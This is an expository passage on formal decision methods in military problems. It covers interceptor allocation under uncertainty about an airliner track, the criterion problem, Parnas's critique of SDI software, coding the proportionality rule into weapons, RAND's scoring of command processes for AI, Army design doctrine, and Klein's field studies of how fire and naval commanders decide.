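Now suppose that B may be a civil airliner. Let q be the probability that it is, and L the loss if the ship destroys it, on the same scale as the 10 and the 4. If B is an airliner and the crew leaves it alone, it does no harm. The two plans worth comparing are to fire once at B and twice at A, or to fire all three at A:

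```
One shot at B, two at A:     0.9 + 1.2(1 − q) + 0.7qL
All three shots at A:        0.27 + 4(1 − q)

One shot at B is better when

    0.7qL < 2.8(1 − q) − 0.63
        L < 3.1/q − 4
```

The term 0.7qL is the chance q that B is an airliner, times the 0.7 chance that the interceptor hits it, times the loss L. At q = 0.05, the crew should fire at B only if L is below 58. This limit falls to 27 at q = 0.1 and to 2.2 at q = 0.5.

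The mathematics is exact but does not supply L. A staff could try to set it by counting lives. If the value of 10 for missile A stands for the deaths of 50 sailors, each unit is worth five lives, and an airliner with 200 people aboard has an L of 40. The crew should fire at q = 0.05 and hold fire at q = 0.1. With 300 people aboard, L is 60 and the crew should hold fire in both cases. But counting a passenger the same as a sailor is a decision, and some governments would not make it. Others would add the damage to an alliance, or the risk that the airline's home country joins the war. An economist could estimate L from a government's past choices, but the estimate would reflect that government's values, and the airline's home country need not accept it.

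A computer can estimate q, but the estimate depends on more than the radar data. Suppose an expert rule set labels 95 out of 100 attackers "hostile", along with one airliner in 100. On a quiet day, when one track in 1,000 is an attacker and the rest are airliners, about 91 per cent of the tracks labelled hostile are airliners. In the middle of an attack, when one track in ten is an attacker, the figure is about 9 per cent, although the program has made no error in either case. On the quiet day the crew should not fire at B, whatever L is, and during the attack it should fire if L is below about 32. Somebody has to judge whether an attack is under way, and the crew of a ship already in a fight will tend to assume that one is. In 1988 a US cruiser with the Aegis air-defence system shot down an Iranian airliner while it was also fighting gunboats.

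The aircraft's uncertain identity violates one of the six requirements for a well-defined problem, the need for a definite test, because no machine can apply a criterion with L missing. It also makes it harder to meet the requirement that the solver can represent whatever it may learn. If someone on the radio claims to be the pilot of a charter flight, q should change, but a program that stores only speed, height and position cannot represent the message.

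### Later shots and a thinking enemy

The table assumed that the crew fires all three shots at once. If there is time to see the result of each shot before firing the next, the crew can do better by firing at A until it is destroyed and then firing any remaining shots at B. There is a 0.7 chance that the first shot destroys A, leaving two shots for B. If the first shot misses and the second hits, one shot is left for B. If both miss, the crew should fire the last shot at A too.

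```
First shot destroys A:       0.70 × 0.36 = 0.252
Second shot destroys A:      0.21 × 1.20 = 0.252
First two shots miss:        0.09 × 7.00 = 0.630

-----
Expected loss                              1.134
```

Checking the results of earlier shots before firing again nearly halves the expected loss of 2.1. In *The Dynamic Weapon-Target Assignment Problem*, Hosein and Athans studied versions of the problem in which the defender assigns weapons in stages like this. They gave values to the threatened assets rather than to the missiles. This matters when two missiles are heading for the same ship, since adding up the missiles' values would count the ship's loss twice.

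The staged version is still easy with two missiles, but with dozens the program has to plan for every combination of hits and misses at each stage. The first requirement the problem fails to meet is that solving it take a practicable amount of computing.

A possible second wave raises a different problem. Firing the third interceptor reduces the expected loss from 4.2 to 2.1, so the crew should fire it only if keeping it is worth less than 2.1. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* adds a cost for each weapon as a second objective, and that cost could include the value of keeping an interceptor in reserve. But this value depends on what the enemy may send in the next hour, which no test range can measure, so the model of what each move does is no longer accurate.

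The same requirement fails if the enemy adapts. Suppose there is a probability d that A is a decoy. The effective value of A is then 10(1 − d), which drops below 4 once d is above 0.6, and the ship should then send two interceptors at B. Engineers can measure how often an interceptor hits, but the enemy chooses d and can change it. An enemy who learns that the program favours the missile that looks more dangerous will make the decoy look dangerous. Game theory has methods for this, such as randomising the defender's choices to make them less predictable. But to use them, the staff must list the enemy's options and goals, and may get both wrong.

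### The choice of criterion

So far the crew has minimised the expected loss, but a different aim can change the best allocation even with the same figures for the interceptors. If the captain cares only about keeping the warship afloat, all three interceptors should go to A, which raises the chance of stopping it from 91 to 97.3 per cent. If the aim is to let nothing through, two shots at A and one at B give the same chance of success, 63.7 per cent, as one at A and two at B.

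During the Second World War, aircraft were badly damaging British merchant ships in the Mediterranean, so the authorities fitted some with anti-aircraft guns and crews. The guns were expensive and in demand elsewhere. Naval Gazing's *OR in the Atlantic* recounts that the first analysis found that ships shot down the attacking aircraft in only 4 per cent of attacks, which seemed too few to justify the guns. The analysts then realised that they should have measured how well the guns protected the ships, since a pilot under fire may aim badly even if nobody hits him. In level bombing attacks, a ship that fired back had a 10 per cent chance of being sunk, against 25 per cent for one that did not, so the merchant ships kept their guns.

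The evidence was observational. Some of the ships that did not fire had guns, and may not have used them because the attack surprised them. A surprised ship would have been in more danger anyway, so some of the difference may be due to warning rather than gunfire. Even so, the analysts had identified the right quantity to measure, and a more precise count of aircraft shot down could not have led them to it.

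The episode also shows how much a formal method can help. People had argued about the guns for nearly a year, and a simple count ended the argument because everyone agreed, once somebody had said it, that the purpose was to save ships. The staff of the ship in the strait has no such agreement.

Choosing a convoy size was less simple. Naval Gazing reports that an attack sank about the same number of ships whatever the size of the convoy. The enemy was also hardly more likely to find a large convoy, so large convoys lost a clearly smaller share of their ships. But they travelled more slowly and crowded the ports, so they delivered less cargo in a given time if nobody attacked. An analyst who minimises losses may therefore recommend a different size from one who maximises deliveries.

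Charles Hitch and Roland McKean, economists at the RAND Corporation, which did research mainly for the US Air Force, called this difficulty the criterion problem and made it central to *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age* (1960). An analyst working on a small part of a war needs a test that fits the aims of the larger operation, and tests that seem sensible for the small part often don't fit those aims. Hitch and McKean warned against two common mistakes. One was to seek the greatest gain at the least cost, since the plan with the least cost is usually to do nothing. The other was to rely on ratios of gain to cost without regard to scale.

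The three interceptors show both mistakes:

| Interceptors used | Best plan | Expected loss | Loss prevented per interceptor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 14.0 | – |
| 1 | One at A | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 2 | One at A, one at B | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 3 | Two at A, one at B | 2.1 | 4.0 |

A crew that maximised the loss prevented per interceptor would fire one and stop, leaving the tanker undefended with two interceptors still in the launcher. A crew that wanted to minimise both losses and interceptor use would find no plan that did both. Recent solvers keep the objectives separate, as *Fully Tensorized GPU-accelerated Multi-population Evolutionary Algorithm for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization Problems* does with interceptions and the use of weapons. Such methods usually produce a Pareto frontier, the set of plans that nobody can improve on one objective without doing worse on the other. All four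 rows of the table are on it. The frontier rules out many bad plans, but the captain still has to choose among these four.

Hitch and McKean recommended that analysts look for criteria closer to the larger aim and examine the consequences of each. This works as long as somebody can describe the larger aim. But when governments decide what a war is for, they have no higher criterion to consult.

### Parnas and the Eastport group

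Engineers know a good deal about the missiles that may attack a ship, but they knew far less in the case that the computer scientist David Parnas examined in 1985. President Reagan had called in 1983 for a defence that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete", and the resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, needed software to run the battle. Parnas joined a panel that advised the programme on computing, then resigned. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) sets out his reasons in eight short essays. He had worked on software for military aircraft for more than eight years, and he told The New York Times (1985) that he did not object to weapons development in general.

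He first argues that the programmers could not know everything they would need to know. Software that recognises a warhead has to rely on assumptions about how warheads and decoys behave, and the attacker could change that behaviour on the day. No one could predict which sensors, weapons and communication links would survive the opening minutes, or how much computing the battle would require.

Testing could not make up for this ignorance. In Parnas's account, large programs become reliable through use, as people find errors and correct them. Programmers had flown out to Navy ships to repair software, and trucks in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. Nobody could stage a realistic nuclear attack to test the software, and a real one would end before programmers could repair it.

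Some researchers hoped to replace testing with mathematical proof. *Computing for SDI* (1985), a note in the files of the artificial intelligence pioneer John McCarthy, argues against Parnas that no law of computer science rules out verifying even the most complex programs. Parnas thought that existing methods could manage only small programs. He also argued that better methods would not solve the problem, because a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and SDI had no trustworthy specification. Any specification might be wrong or incomplete, and the proof would not reveal this. In the terms used for the air-track rule, the program would be verified but not validated.

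He was harsher about expert rules. He wrote that the rules designers get from specialists turn out to be inconsistent, incomplete and inaccurate. Designers add a new rule whenever they find a case the old ones miss, until nobody can predict what the program will do. He thought some of the tasks had no specialists to ask, because he doubted that anyone could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight.

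The rest of the panel disagreed with his conclusion but accepted much of his evidence. The Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985) agreed that no full-scale test was possible short of war, that software of this size would contain errors, and that neither program verification nor expert systems would be enough. It also agreed that the military had not worked out its requirements, but called the problem "imprecisely posed in the best sense" because the objective was clear and research could explore the means.

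The panel proposed changing the design. Contractors had planned the sensors and weapons first and left the software for later. The panel wanted hardware and software developed together, with small groups of satellites that could fight largely on their own. It estimated that tight coordination across the whole system would improve performance by only about 20 per cent, while causing many of the problems with reliability and testing. If the groups depended little on one another, engineers could test a few and infer how the whole system would perform. The panel compared this with nuclear missiles, which nobody had tested in an all-out attack either. If a missile has been on target in 16 of 20 tests, planners apply that rate to the whole force, because one missile's failure does not usually cause another's.

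The calculation for a layered defence, like the assignment formula, depends on independence. Suppose a defence has three layers and each stops 80 per cent of the warheads that reach it. If the layers fail independently, 0.2³ of the warheads get through, or 8 in 1,000. If the attacker then brings a new decoy that cuts each layer's rate to 40 per cent, the leakage rises to 0.6³, or 216 in 1,000. Tests of each layer against the old decoys would have given 80 per cent every time. Loose coordination prevents one computer's fault from spreading to the others, but it does not protect against a false assumption built into all of them. The diversity among the parts that the panel hoped for would partly help, since the same decoy may not work against different sensors.

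The two sides also used different tests of success. Parnas took the president's stated goal literally and asked whether anyone could have very high confidence that the system would work on its first use. The Eastport Study Group did not expect early deployments to give a near-perfect defence and thought they would mainly make a Soviet attack less certain to succeed. A system that stopped half the warheads would fail the first test but might do well on the second. When critics questioned the system's purpose, Cohen and Seitz, in *Star Wars Software*, replied for the group that proposing national policy had not been its job. This fairly described the group's instructions, but its verdict that the software was feasible still depended on how good the defence had to be.

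The argument over software for the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) went on for years. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, found a significant chance that such a system would fail catastrophically because of its software. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* disputed that finding. The United States never deployed the system, so neither side's prediction was tested.

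Parnas's case is strong against a near-perfect shield that has to work the first time, but much weaker against the ship's defences. He granted that engineers can write complete and precise requirements, and that this is easy when they have built a similar system before. A navy can fire interceptors at target drones, study the results and correct the program before the next voyage. But his point about assumptions that an enemy can change still applies in the strait.

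### Encoding proportionality

The comparison between L and the value of stopping a missile resembles the proportionality rule in the law of war. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

It does not govern the decision about track B directly. An airliner is not a lawful target at all, so the crew's duty there is to distinguish it from an attacker and to take feasible steps to check. Proportionality would matter if headquarters considered bombing the battery on the coast that launched the missiles, with a fishing village beside it. The simplest way to put the rule into a program would be:

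```
Attack only if   C ≤ k · M
```

C is the expected number of civilian deaths, M is a score for the military advantage, and k is the number of deaths that one unit of advantage can justify. Armed forces already estimate C with tables and software that take account of the weapon, the buildings and the time of day, but M and k are much harder to estimate.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known attempt to build such a rule into a weapon. His *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) describes an "ethical governor", a program that checks every attack another program proposes. The attack may go ahead only if the robot's orders require it and neither the law of war nor the rules of engagement forbid it. The governor then searches the available weapons, aiming patterns and release positions for the combination that will destroy the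 target with the least harm to civilians. If even that combination would cause more harm than the target's military importance justifies, the governor blocks the attack.

Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist, replied in *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare* (2012) that this mixes an easy problem with a hard one. Software can help with the easy problem of choosing the weapon that does least harm. The hard problem is deciding whether the advantage justifies any civilian deaths at all, for which there is no agreed measure. In the formula, the governor's search reduces C but does not change k, which the designers set. A program could find that a small bomb at night would kill two villagers, while a large one by day would kill twelve. Finding this is valuable, and in many cases may matter more than the exact value of k.

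The military lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher argued in *"Out of the Loop"* (2013) that commanders could set a cautious limit on civilian harm for each type of target before the battle and adjust it as the situation changed. The 2003 invasion of Iraq offers a precedent, since US commanders needed approval from the secretary of defense for strikes that they expected to kill more than 30 civilians. But that number only determined who made the decision, and someone still had to judge whether each strike was lawful.

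M is also difficult because it depends on the state of the campaign. Destroying the battery is worth a great deal if it has missiles left and a convoy is due tomorrow, but little if it has none left. When it ratified the protocol, the United Kingdom declared that it understood the advantage to be that of the attack as a whole, not of its separate parts. A program must therefore identify where one attack ends and another begins, which depends on the campaign plan. A limit that a commander set on Monday could be badly wrong by Thursday, even if the program applies it exactly as specified.

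People do not agree on k either. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the international tribunal in The Hague thought it unlikely that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would assign the same relative values to military advantage and civilian injury. It proposed the judgment of a "reasonable military commander" as the standard. Critics of coding the rule can cite this as proof that no number is adequate. Arkin's side can answer that a human commander also applies some value of k, without stating it, and may do so while frightened or angry. Arkin's standard was that a robot should behave better than soldiers do, which is a good reply to anyone who demands a perfect machine. But this standard does not give a value for k, and it requires a way of scoring the soldiers' decisions that both sides would accept.

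Later writers have mostly aimed at something narrower than Arkin's robot. The law professor Ashley Deeks, in *Coding the Law of Armed Conflict*, argued that armed forces should begin translating the law into code, while recognising how much of it is open to interpretation. Tomasz Zurek, Jonathan Kwik and Tom van Engers (2023), in *Model of a Military Autonomous Device Following International Humanitarian Law*, broke the law on targeting into separate tests and the variables each needs. Such a model shows which inputs a commander has to provide, even if nobody connects it to a weapon.

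It could also check whether the commanders' decisions are consistent. Suppose the staff scores a radar at 4 and approves a strike on it with 12 expected deaths, then scores a command post at 6 and rejects a strike with 9. The approval implies that k is at least 3, but the rejection implies that it is below 1.5. A program can report this conflict instantly. The staff may have had a good reason that the scores left out, such as a school near the command post, or it may have made a mistake. The officers would have to review both cases to find out which.

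## How analysts and armed forces classify military problems

Few military problems are as well structured as the missile attack or as ill-structured as the ship's month in the strait. Much of the work in a headquarters falls between the two. Analysts and armed forces have classified this work in several ways, partly to decide how much of it to give to computers.

### RAND's scores

In 2019 the US Air Force's research laboratory asked RAND where AI could help with command and control. Programs had recently beaten expert players at Go, poker and StarCraft II. In *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control*, Walsh, Menthe and colleagues (2021) compared such games with the work of a military staff. They drew up ten characteristics that make a problem hard, using earlier lists that included Rittel and Webber's properties of wicked problems. They then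 scored each one from 0 (absent) to 4 (present to a large extent) in ten games or test environments and ten command processes.

Two members of the team scored each game, and their scores never differed by more than one point. For each command process, the team interviewed one serving or retired officer who had done that job for at least two years. The officer gave examples from the work and then picked a score from a scale that gave a definition and an example for each score. On tempo, for example, a process scores 1 if it needs responses within days and 4 if it needs them within seconds.

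When any score above 0 counts as present, the games had 30 per cent of the characteristics and the command processes had 93 per cent. The median game had 2.5 of the ten characteristics, and the median command process had nine. With a threshold of 2, the percentages are 28 for the games and 70 for the command processes, a smaller but still large gap.

The table below gives averages calculated from the published scores, alongside two of the command processes. A higher score always means a harder problem.

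| Characteristic | Games, average | Command processes, average | Tomahawk planning | Intelligence preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast tempo | 3.4 | 2.2 | 2 | 1 |
| Changing conditions | 0.0 | 2.3 | 1 | 3 |
| Many possible situations and actions | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1 | 2 |
| Hard to divide into parts | 1.1 | 2.1 | 1 | 3 |
| Scarce data | 0.2 | 2.9 | 3 | 3 |
| Clutter and noise | 0.1 | 2.2 | 1 | 3 |
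| Chance in the results of actions | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Unclear goals | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0 | 3 |
| Incomplete information | 0.9 | 2.6 | 2 | 3 |
| High stakes | 0.1 | 2.8 | 2 | 3 |

The games are faster than the command processes but about as complex, because a planner can ignore most real-world detail. The two differ most in data and stakes. Programs can practise Go and chess without limit, but personnel recovery, the study's term for finding a missing airman and confirming his identity, has no simulator and only dozens of past cases to learn from.

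### Where the goals are unclear

RAND's scores support treating unclear goals as the main obstacle to formal methods for only some of the ten processes, though writers on wicked problems often do so. Unclear goals average 1.1, the second-lowest figure in the column, with three processes scoring 0 and only three scoring 2 or more. Scarce data average 2.9 and incomplete information 2.6, and neither scores below 2 for any process.

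Tomahawk planning is one of the processes that score 0 for unclear goals. The Tomahawk is a cruise missile that ships and submarines fire at targets on land, and the planner has to get it to its target at a set time. It can fly countless paths, but the planner only has to set waypoints. Planners also prepare for failed launches and for submarines being out of contact below periscope depth, but neither makes the goal less clear. The ten scores for Tomahawk planning add up to 14, the lowest total of any command process, while the card game bridge gets 15. Adding the scores is crude, since nobody has shown that one step in tempo matters as much as one step in stakes, but the totals suggest that part of an attack can be about as tractable as a card game.

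Intelligence preparation of the battlefield scores 3 on seven of the ten characteristics and has the highest score for unclear goals. In this process, an Army staff collects and organises intelligence for whoever is planning the operation. The staff must find relevant information, but what is relevant depends on a plan the commander has not yet chosen. In the strait, a staff that expects seizures would study the habits of the patrol boats' crews, while one that wants to reassure insurers would study how they set premiums. Counting reports would not show which staff's work was more useful.

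The low average score for unclear goals shows only that goals are often clear by the time a job reaches a specialist. They may still have been hard to set. Walsh and colleagues counted goals as clear if the values of the outcomes were known and quantifiable, and each officer judged the job as someone doing it. A Tomahawk planner does not choose the target, and the staff that writes the daily air attack plan works from a ranked list of targets supplied by others. The Army's planning procedure for units with a command staff scores 2 for unclear goals, while its counterpart for smaller units scores 0, as one would expect if the higher headquarters had already clarified the goals. Tolk and Kunde ran into the same difficulty when they tried to separate complete decisions from partial ones, because an operations plan looks complete on its own but is part of a campaign.

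A measurable goal may also be narrower than the purpose it serves. The officer who scored sensor management (controlling the radar on an airborne warning aircraft) gave it only 1 for unclear goals. The crew can measure the quality of its tracks by their delay, resolution and alignment. But it could have an excellent track of every aircraft in the area and still not know which one intends to attack.

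### What the scores cannot show

Because only one officer scored each command process, Walsh and colleagues could not check whether two officers would have agreed. They also chose the processes for variety, so 93 per cent is not an estimate for military work in general. A document they cite, which lists more than 700 technical requirements for the US Air Force's air operations centres, gives a rough idea of how much of that work involves judgment. About 44 per cent of the requirements involve changing information, such as turning a commander's guidance into an attack plan, and the rest involve only storing it or passing it on.

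The scores do not fully support the study's conclusion that the ten command processes "exemplify wicked problems". Two of the ten characteristics, tempo and stakes, do not make a problem ill-structured, as the missile attack showed. The list also omits two characteristics central to Rittel and Webber's account: whether experts agree on what the problem is, and whether anyone can list all the possible moves.

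The scores compare problems and do not measure how often any system failed. A panel of AI researchers next judged which capabilities each characteristic calls for. For each important pairing of characteristic and capability, Walsh and colleagues multiplied the problem's score by the AI system's score, then added up the results. For chess, an old search method called alpha-beta pruning got 85, while AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself, got 33, even though AlphaZero is the stronger player. The older method scored higher because people can explain and check its moves, which the researchers argued matters more outside games. That priority is reasonable, but it means a high total does not predict good results. In chess, anyone can compare the totals with the outcomes of games, which is much harder for a command process.

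None of the ten AI systems in the 2021 study was a large language model. Scarce data might matter less today, because a language model can draft a rescue plan without first training on thousands of rescues. But with few past cases, it would still be hard to check whether the plan was good.

Scholl, Briggs and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, did measure performance, though on a narrow task. The report is the fifth volume of a RAND series that also covers cybersecurity, predictive maintenance and wargames. In simulations of aircraft entering defended airspace, they compared routes planned by operations research with routes planned by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The learning program typically did worse, which did not surprise them, since operations research is designed for well-posed problems.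 But it could respond better to changes, such as an air-defence battery appearing mid-flight, and supply a new route in seconds rather than minutes. They recommended it for planning the routes of uncrewed aircraft, with operators reviewing the results.

They also warned that AI specialists who do not know mission planning may be unable to write a suitable reward function, the score that the program learns to maximise. For example, if the function rewards only a short flight and a low risk of being shot down, the program may choose a route that reveals the target to the enemy an hour early. An experienced mission planner would know to penalise such a route.

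### How doctrine sorts problems

The US Army's pamphlet *Commander's Appreciation and Campaign Design* (2008) instead classified problems by how far professionals agree about them. A well-structured problem is self-evident, and a known technique gives a checkable answer. With a medium-structured problem, professionals agree on what the problem is but may prefer different solutions. With an ill-structured problem, they disagree about the problem, the solution and the result they want, so they have to start from a shared hypothesis and revise it as they learn.

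By this test, the missile attack is well-structured. Planning a month of patrols would be medium-structured if everyone accepted that the purpose was to prevent seizures, but choosing the purpose is ill-structured. A commander can apply the test in an afternoon by asking several officers to write down the problem separately. However, officers who went to the same staff college may agree on a wrong answer. If they all assume that the patrol boats have come to seize tankers when the crews are protecting a smuggling route, the test will classify the problem as medium-structured and the plan will address the wrong problem.

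The Army brought design into its main planning manual in 2010 and later called it the Army Design Methodology. A staff first describes the situation as it is and as the commander would like it to be. It then identifies the obstacles and develops a broad approach to them. The staff uses the ordinary planning process to turn that approach into orders, and is supposed to restate the problem if events do not fit it.

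The Armed Forces Journal article on war planning welcomed the 2008 pamphlet but argued that a draft manual based on it had lost an essential point. The draft seemed to imply that planners could proceed with the plan once the commander had framed the problem, although the first statement of a problem is often incomplete or wrong. The article also objected to planning for an "end state", since wicked problems have no natural end, and suggested aiming for conditions that a force can sustain. It said planners for Iraq should have prepared for the possibility that the Iraqi government could not run the country after the regime fell.

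These criticisms rest on a distinction between structural and interactive complexity. Deployment is structurally complex because it has many parts, but they behave predictably, so the article treats it as an engineering problem. Fighting is interactively complex because the opponent responds, and a small change may have a large effect. Experience in air operations supports part of this. According to Walsh and colleagues, 20 to 40 per cent of sorties in the 1991 Gulf War changed between planning and execution.

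The distinction between deployment and fighting is less clear than the article suggests. Tomahawk planning is part of fighting an adversary, yet it has clear goals and a fairly simple structure. Deployment is no longer purely an engineering problem when the enemy mines the port. A planner would do better to ask which parts of the work an opponent can affect, and how quickly, than to classify whole activities as deployment or fighting.

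Critics of design objected that its guidance was too vague to use. In "A Case Against Systemic Operational Design" (2009), Milan Vego, a professor at the US Naval War College, criticised an Israeli method that had influenced the US Army's version of design, partly for its obscure language. The US Army historian Matt Matthews reported in *We Were Caught Unprepared* (2008) that Israeli officers had struggled to understand the doctrine behind their orders in the 2006 war in Lebanon. An order to make the enemy "incoherent", for example, does not specify which ground to capture.

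Supporters can reply that detailed instructions would defeat the purpose. The Armed Forces Journal article argues that doctrine can teach officers how to think about ill-structured problems but should not dictate what to think, and it warns against turning joint doctrine's 17 elements of campaign design into a checklist. This is a fair answer to anyone who wants a procedure, but it leaves commanders with no good way to tell whether a staff has used the method well. Nobody can check a staff's framing of a problem the way a tester can check whether a program correctly labels a track at 401 knots, and a bad outcome may be due to the framing, the plan or luck.

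In *Command and Control in the Future*, written for the UK Ministry of Defence's centre for concepts and doctrine, Black, Lucas and colleagues (2024) distinguish simple, complicated, complex and complex adaptive systems, but report that researchers have no agreed definition of complexity. They found that neither theorists nor practitioners have a robust way to measure whether a decision worked when small causes can have disproportionate effects. For that reason, they thought it hard to say whether military problems were becoming more complex or just complex in new ways. They wanted British forces to move away from step-by-step planning and rigid hierarchies for complex problems, but expected these older methods to remain useful for other problems. A headquarters would then use several methods at once, and someone would have to decide which method to use for each problem.

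NATO's 1999 code of best practice, which Tolk and Kunde describe, bases that choice on what a machine can do. A simple decision follows directly from the known facts. An automatable decision would follow from facts that are not all known yet, so a computer can watch for the missing ones and help the commander act in time. An example in the strait would be an order to move towards the tankers if the patrol boats leave harbour. A program could watch the harbour, but only because the captain had already decided what to do. The code defines the remaining decisions as complex, meaning that machines cannot take them over. This definition is not evidence that machines would fail at any particular decision placed in the category.

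### Dividing a process into parts

All these schemes allow one piece of work to contain different kinds of problems. Walsh and colleagues therefore suggested either starting with processes that have fewer of the difficult characteristics or using AI only for suitable subtasks within a larger process. *Semi-Structured Decision Processes* (Kaliardos, 1999), a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had already described a way to divide a process like this.

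Kaliardos classified processes rather than problems because Simon had found no clear boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems. A process is structured if people can reduce it to well-defined rules, as they can with a traditional computer algorithm, and unstructured if they cannot. Most decisions involve both kinds of process. A pilot who sets an altitude on an autopilot may be unable to state every reason for choosing it, while the autopilot follows exact rules to hold it. Kaliardos accepted that these labels are partly subjective and used them to describe current knowledge rather than a permanent limit on machines, since a process may become structured as people come to understand it.

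He tried the idea on a robot for scouting a hostile city, whose work he divided into six functions. For path planning, a remote operator watches the robot's video and sets waypoints, and a computer finds the best route between them by distance or fuel. The operator can take over at any time. This uses the strengths of both, but the computer receives the waypoints without the operator's reasons for choosing them. An operator might choose a longer street to keep the robot away from some windows. If rubble then blocks that street, the computer may send the robot past the windows because that is the shortest detour. A designer could add the windows to the map as a hazard, but only after someone had realised they mattered.

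Kaliardos also warned that functions can be "myopic", each deciding without regard to the whole system's goals. Suppose strike and reconnaissance aircraft share two refuelling flights. The strike planners value their first flight at 6 and their second at 4, assuming they will have current photographs of the target. The reconnaissance planners value theirs at 3 and 1. Without new photographs, the strikes are worth half as much.

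```
Both flights to strike, as the planners score it:    6 + 4 = 10
One flight each:                                     6 + 3 = 9
Both flights to strike, with no new photographs:     10 / 2 = 5
```

A program that only adds up the planners' figures will give both flights to the strike aircraft and get 5, when sharing them would have produced 9. Both sets of planners worked correctly from their own assumptions. Once someone notices the dependence, a programmer can add it to the formula, which supports Simon's view that joining the parts is more work of the same kind. In practice, staffs often rely on people to notice such dependences. The cells that prepare the US Air Force's daily attack plan each handle one type of mission but sit together so they can coordinate.

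Automating one part can also change how people do the others, and testing the automated part on its own would not reveal such changes. Kaliardos pointed out that replacing an analogue display with a digital one leaves the computer's rules unchanged but may alter the operator's judgment in ways the designer cannot predict. People monitoring a machine may also become bored and lose track of the situation, which is dangerous if they have to take over.

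RAND's scores suggest that command processes are easier to divide when their goals are clear. The three processes that score 0 for unclear goals all score 1 for being hard to divide, while the other seven score 2 or 3. This may be a coincidence or a habit of scoring, since there are only ten processes and each pair of scores relies on one officer. But the link is plausible, because handing over part of a job requires saying what that part should achieve.

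## Field studies of how experienced commanders decide

A designer who wants to give part of a commander's job to a program has to find out how good commanders do it. In 1985 the US Army paid a research firm run by the psychologist Gary Klein to study decisions under extreme time pressure, partly as groundwork for decision aids. Klein's team chose city fire commanders, who direct crews and equipment at a fire and whose mistakes can kill people. Similar projects followed, and by the end of the decade researchers called the field naturalistic decision making, the study of how people use experience to make decisions in real settings.

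### Reconstructing a decision

*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) describes interviews with 26 fire officers who had an average of 23 years' experience. The researchers had first tried riding along to fires, but serious ones were too rare to make this worthwhile. In the interviews, each officer chose a difficult or unusual incident and told the whole story without interruption. The interviewers then built a timeline and asked what the officer had seen, known and wanted at each stage.

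The interviewers looked for decision points, moments at which an officer could have done something else. The officers rarely remembered any, because they felt they had simply done what the situation required. The interviewers therefore asked what a foolish novice might have done, and sometimes suggested an alternative. The interviewers looked first for rules and deliberate comparisons, and asked about other ways of choosing only when they found neither.

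Coding each incident took three to seven hours. Other team members read and questioned every analysis, but nobody measured how often two people would agree if they coded the same interview separately.

### What the fire commanders reported

The 32 incidents contained 156 decision points. Three of the incidents came from a single fire at an oil pumping station, which the table shows separately.

| How the commander chose | Other incidents | Pumping-station fire |
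|---|---|---|
| Recognised a familiar pattern | 117 (87%) | 10 (45%) |
| Compared options | 10 (7%) | 8 (36%) |
| Worked out a new option | 7 (5%) | 4 (18%) |
| Total | 134 | 22 |

Overall, the commanders recognised a familiar pattern at 81 per cent of the decision points and compared options at 12 per cent. When they did compare, they considered only one or two factors, such as time or risk. They made 78 per cent of the decisions in less than a minute.

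The pumping-station fire burned for almost a week. The local firefighters had never dealt with anything like it, nobody was clearly in charge at first, and groups sometimes discussed a decision for hours. Planning a campaign at a headquarters is more like fighting that fire than fighting a house fire. It was only one fire, but it is a reason not to apply the 81 per cent figure to military planning in general.

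The percentages also depend on what counts as a decision. Klein and colleagues identified more than one option at only 28 of the 156 decision points, and they say in their discussion that the commanders compared options at 16 of those 28, or 57 per cent. The interviews are therefore good evidence that experienced commanders seldom see more than one option, but they do not show that commanders avoid comparing options when they do see several.

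### Naval combat-information teams

The best-known military study took the same approach to the combat information center, where a warship's crew tracks and fights aircraft. For *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center* (1993), Kaempf, Miller and Wolf interviewed 31 experienced people from Aegis cruisers about 14 incidents and identified 183 decisions. Of these, 103 were about what was happening, such as whether an aircraft was a threat, and the rest were about what to do. *Decision Making in Complex Naval Command-and-Control Environments* (Kaempf, Klein and colleagues, 1996) is a fuller study, apparently of the same incidents.

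Klein (1997) reports in *Implications of the Naturalistic Decision Making Framework for Information Dominance* that the officers matched the features of the situation to a known category in 87 per cent of their judgments about what was happening. In 12 per cent they built a story to explain the evidence. One crew, for example, explained an aircraft's erratic course by supposing it was a lost helicopter looking for its carrier.

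Klein's summary covers 78 choices of action. The officers made 78 per cent of these without deliberately evaluating the action. They imagined carrying out the action in another 18 per cent, and compared the strengths and weaknesses of different options in only 4 per cent. These figures also come from the officers' accounts of their own past thinking.

Klein treats the results as evidence that commanders rely on recognition, but the results are also consistent with following rules. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, cite the same line of research and report that officers recognised which tactic applied under the rules of engagement in 94 per cent of their choices of action. Once a crew had decided what an aircraft was, the response was largely set in advance. Much of the difficulty lay in deciding what the aircraft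 was, and the formula for assigning interceptors also needs outside help with that decision.

### The recognition-primed decision model

Klein's team turned the fire interviews into a model of how experienced people choose without comparing, and later refined it. It has four steps:

1. The commander recognises the situation as a familiar type. Along with this come the cues to watch, what to expect next, the goals that are reasonable and a typical action.
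2. If the situation is unclear or something unexpected happens, the commander tries to diagnose it by matching features or building a story.
3. If there is time, the commander imagines carrying out the typical action in this particular place.
4. If the action seems likely to work, the commander orders it. If it has a flaw, the commander tries to fix it, and if that fails, moves on to the next most typical action.

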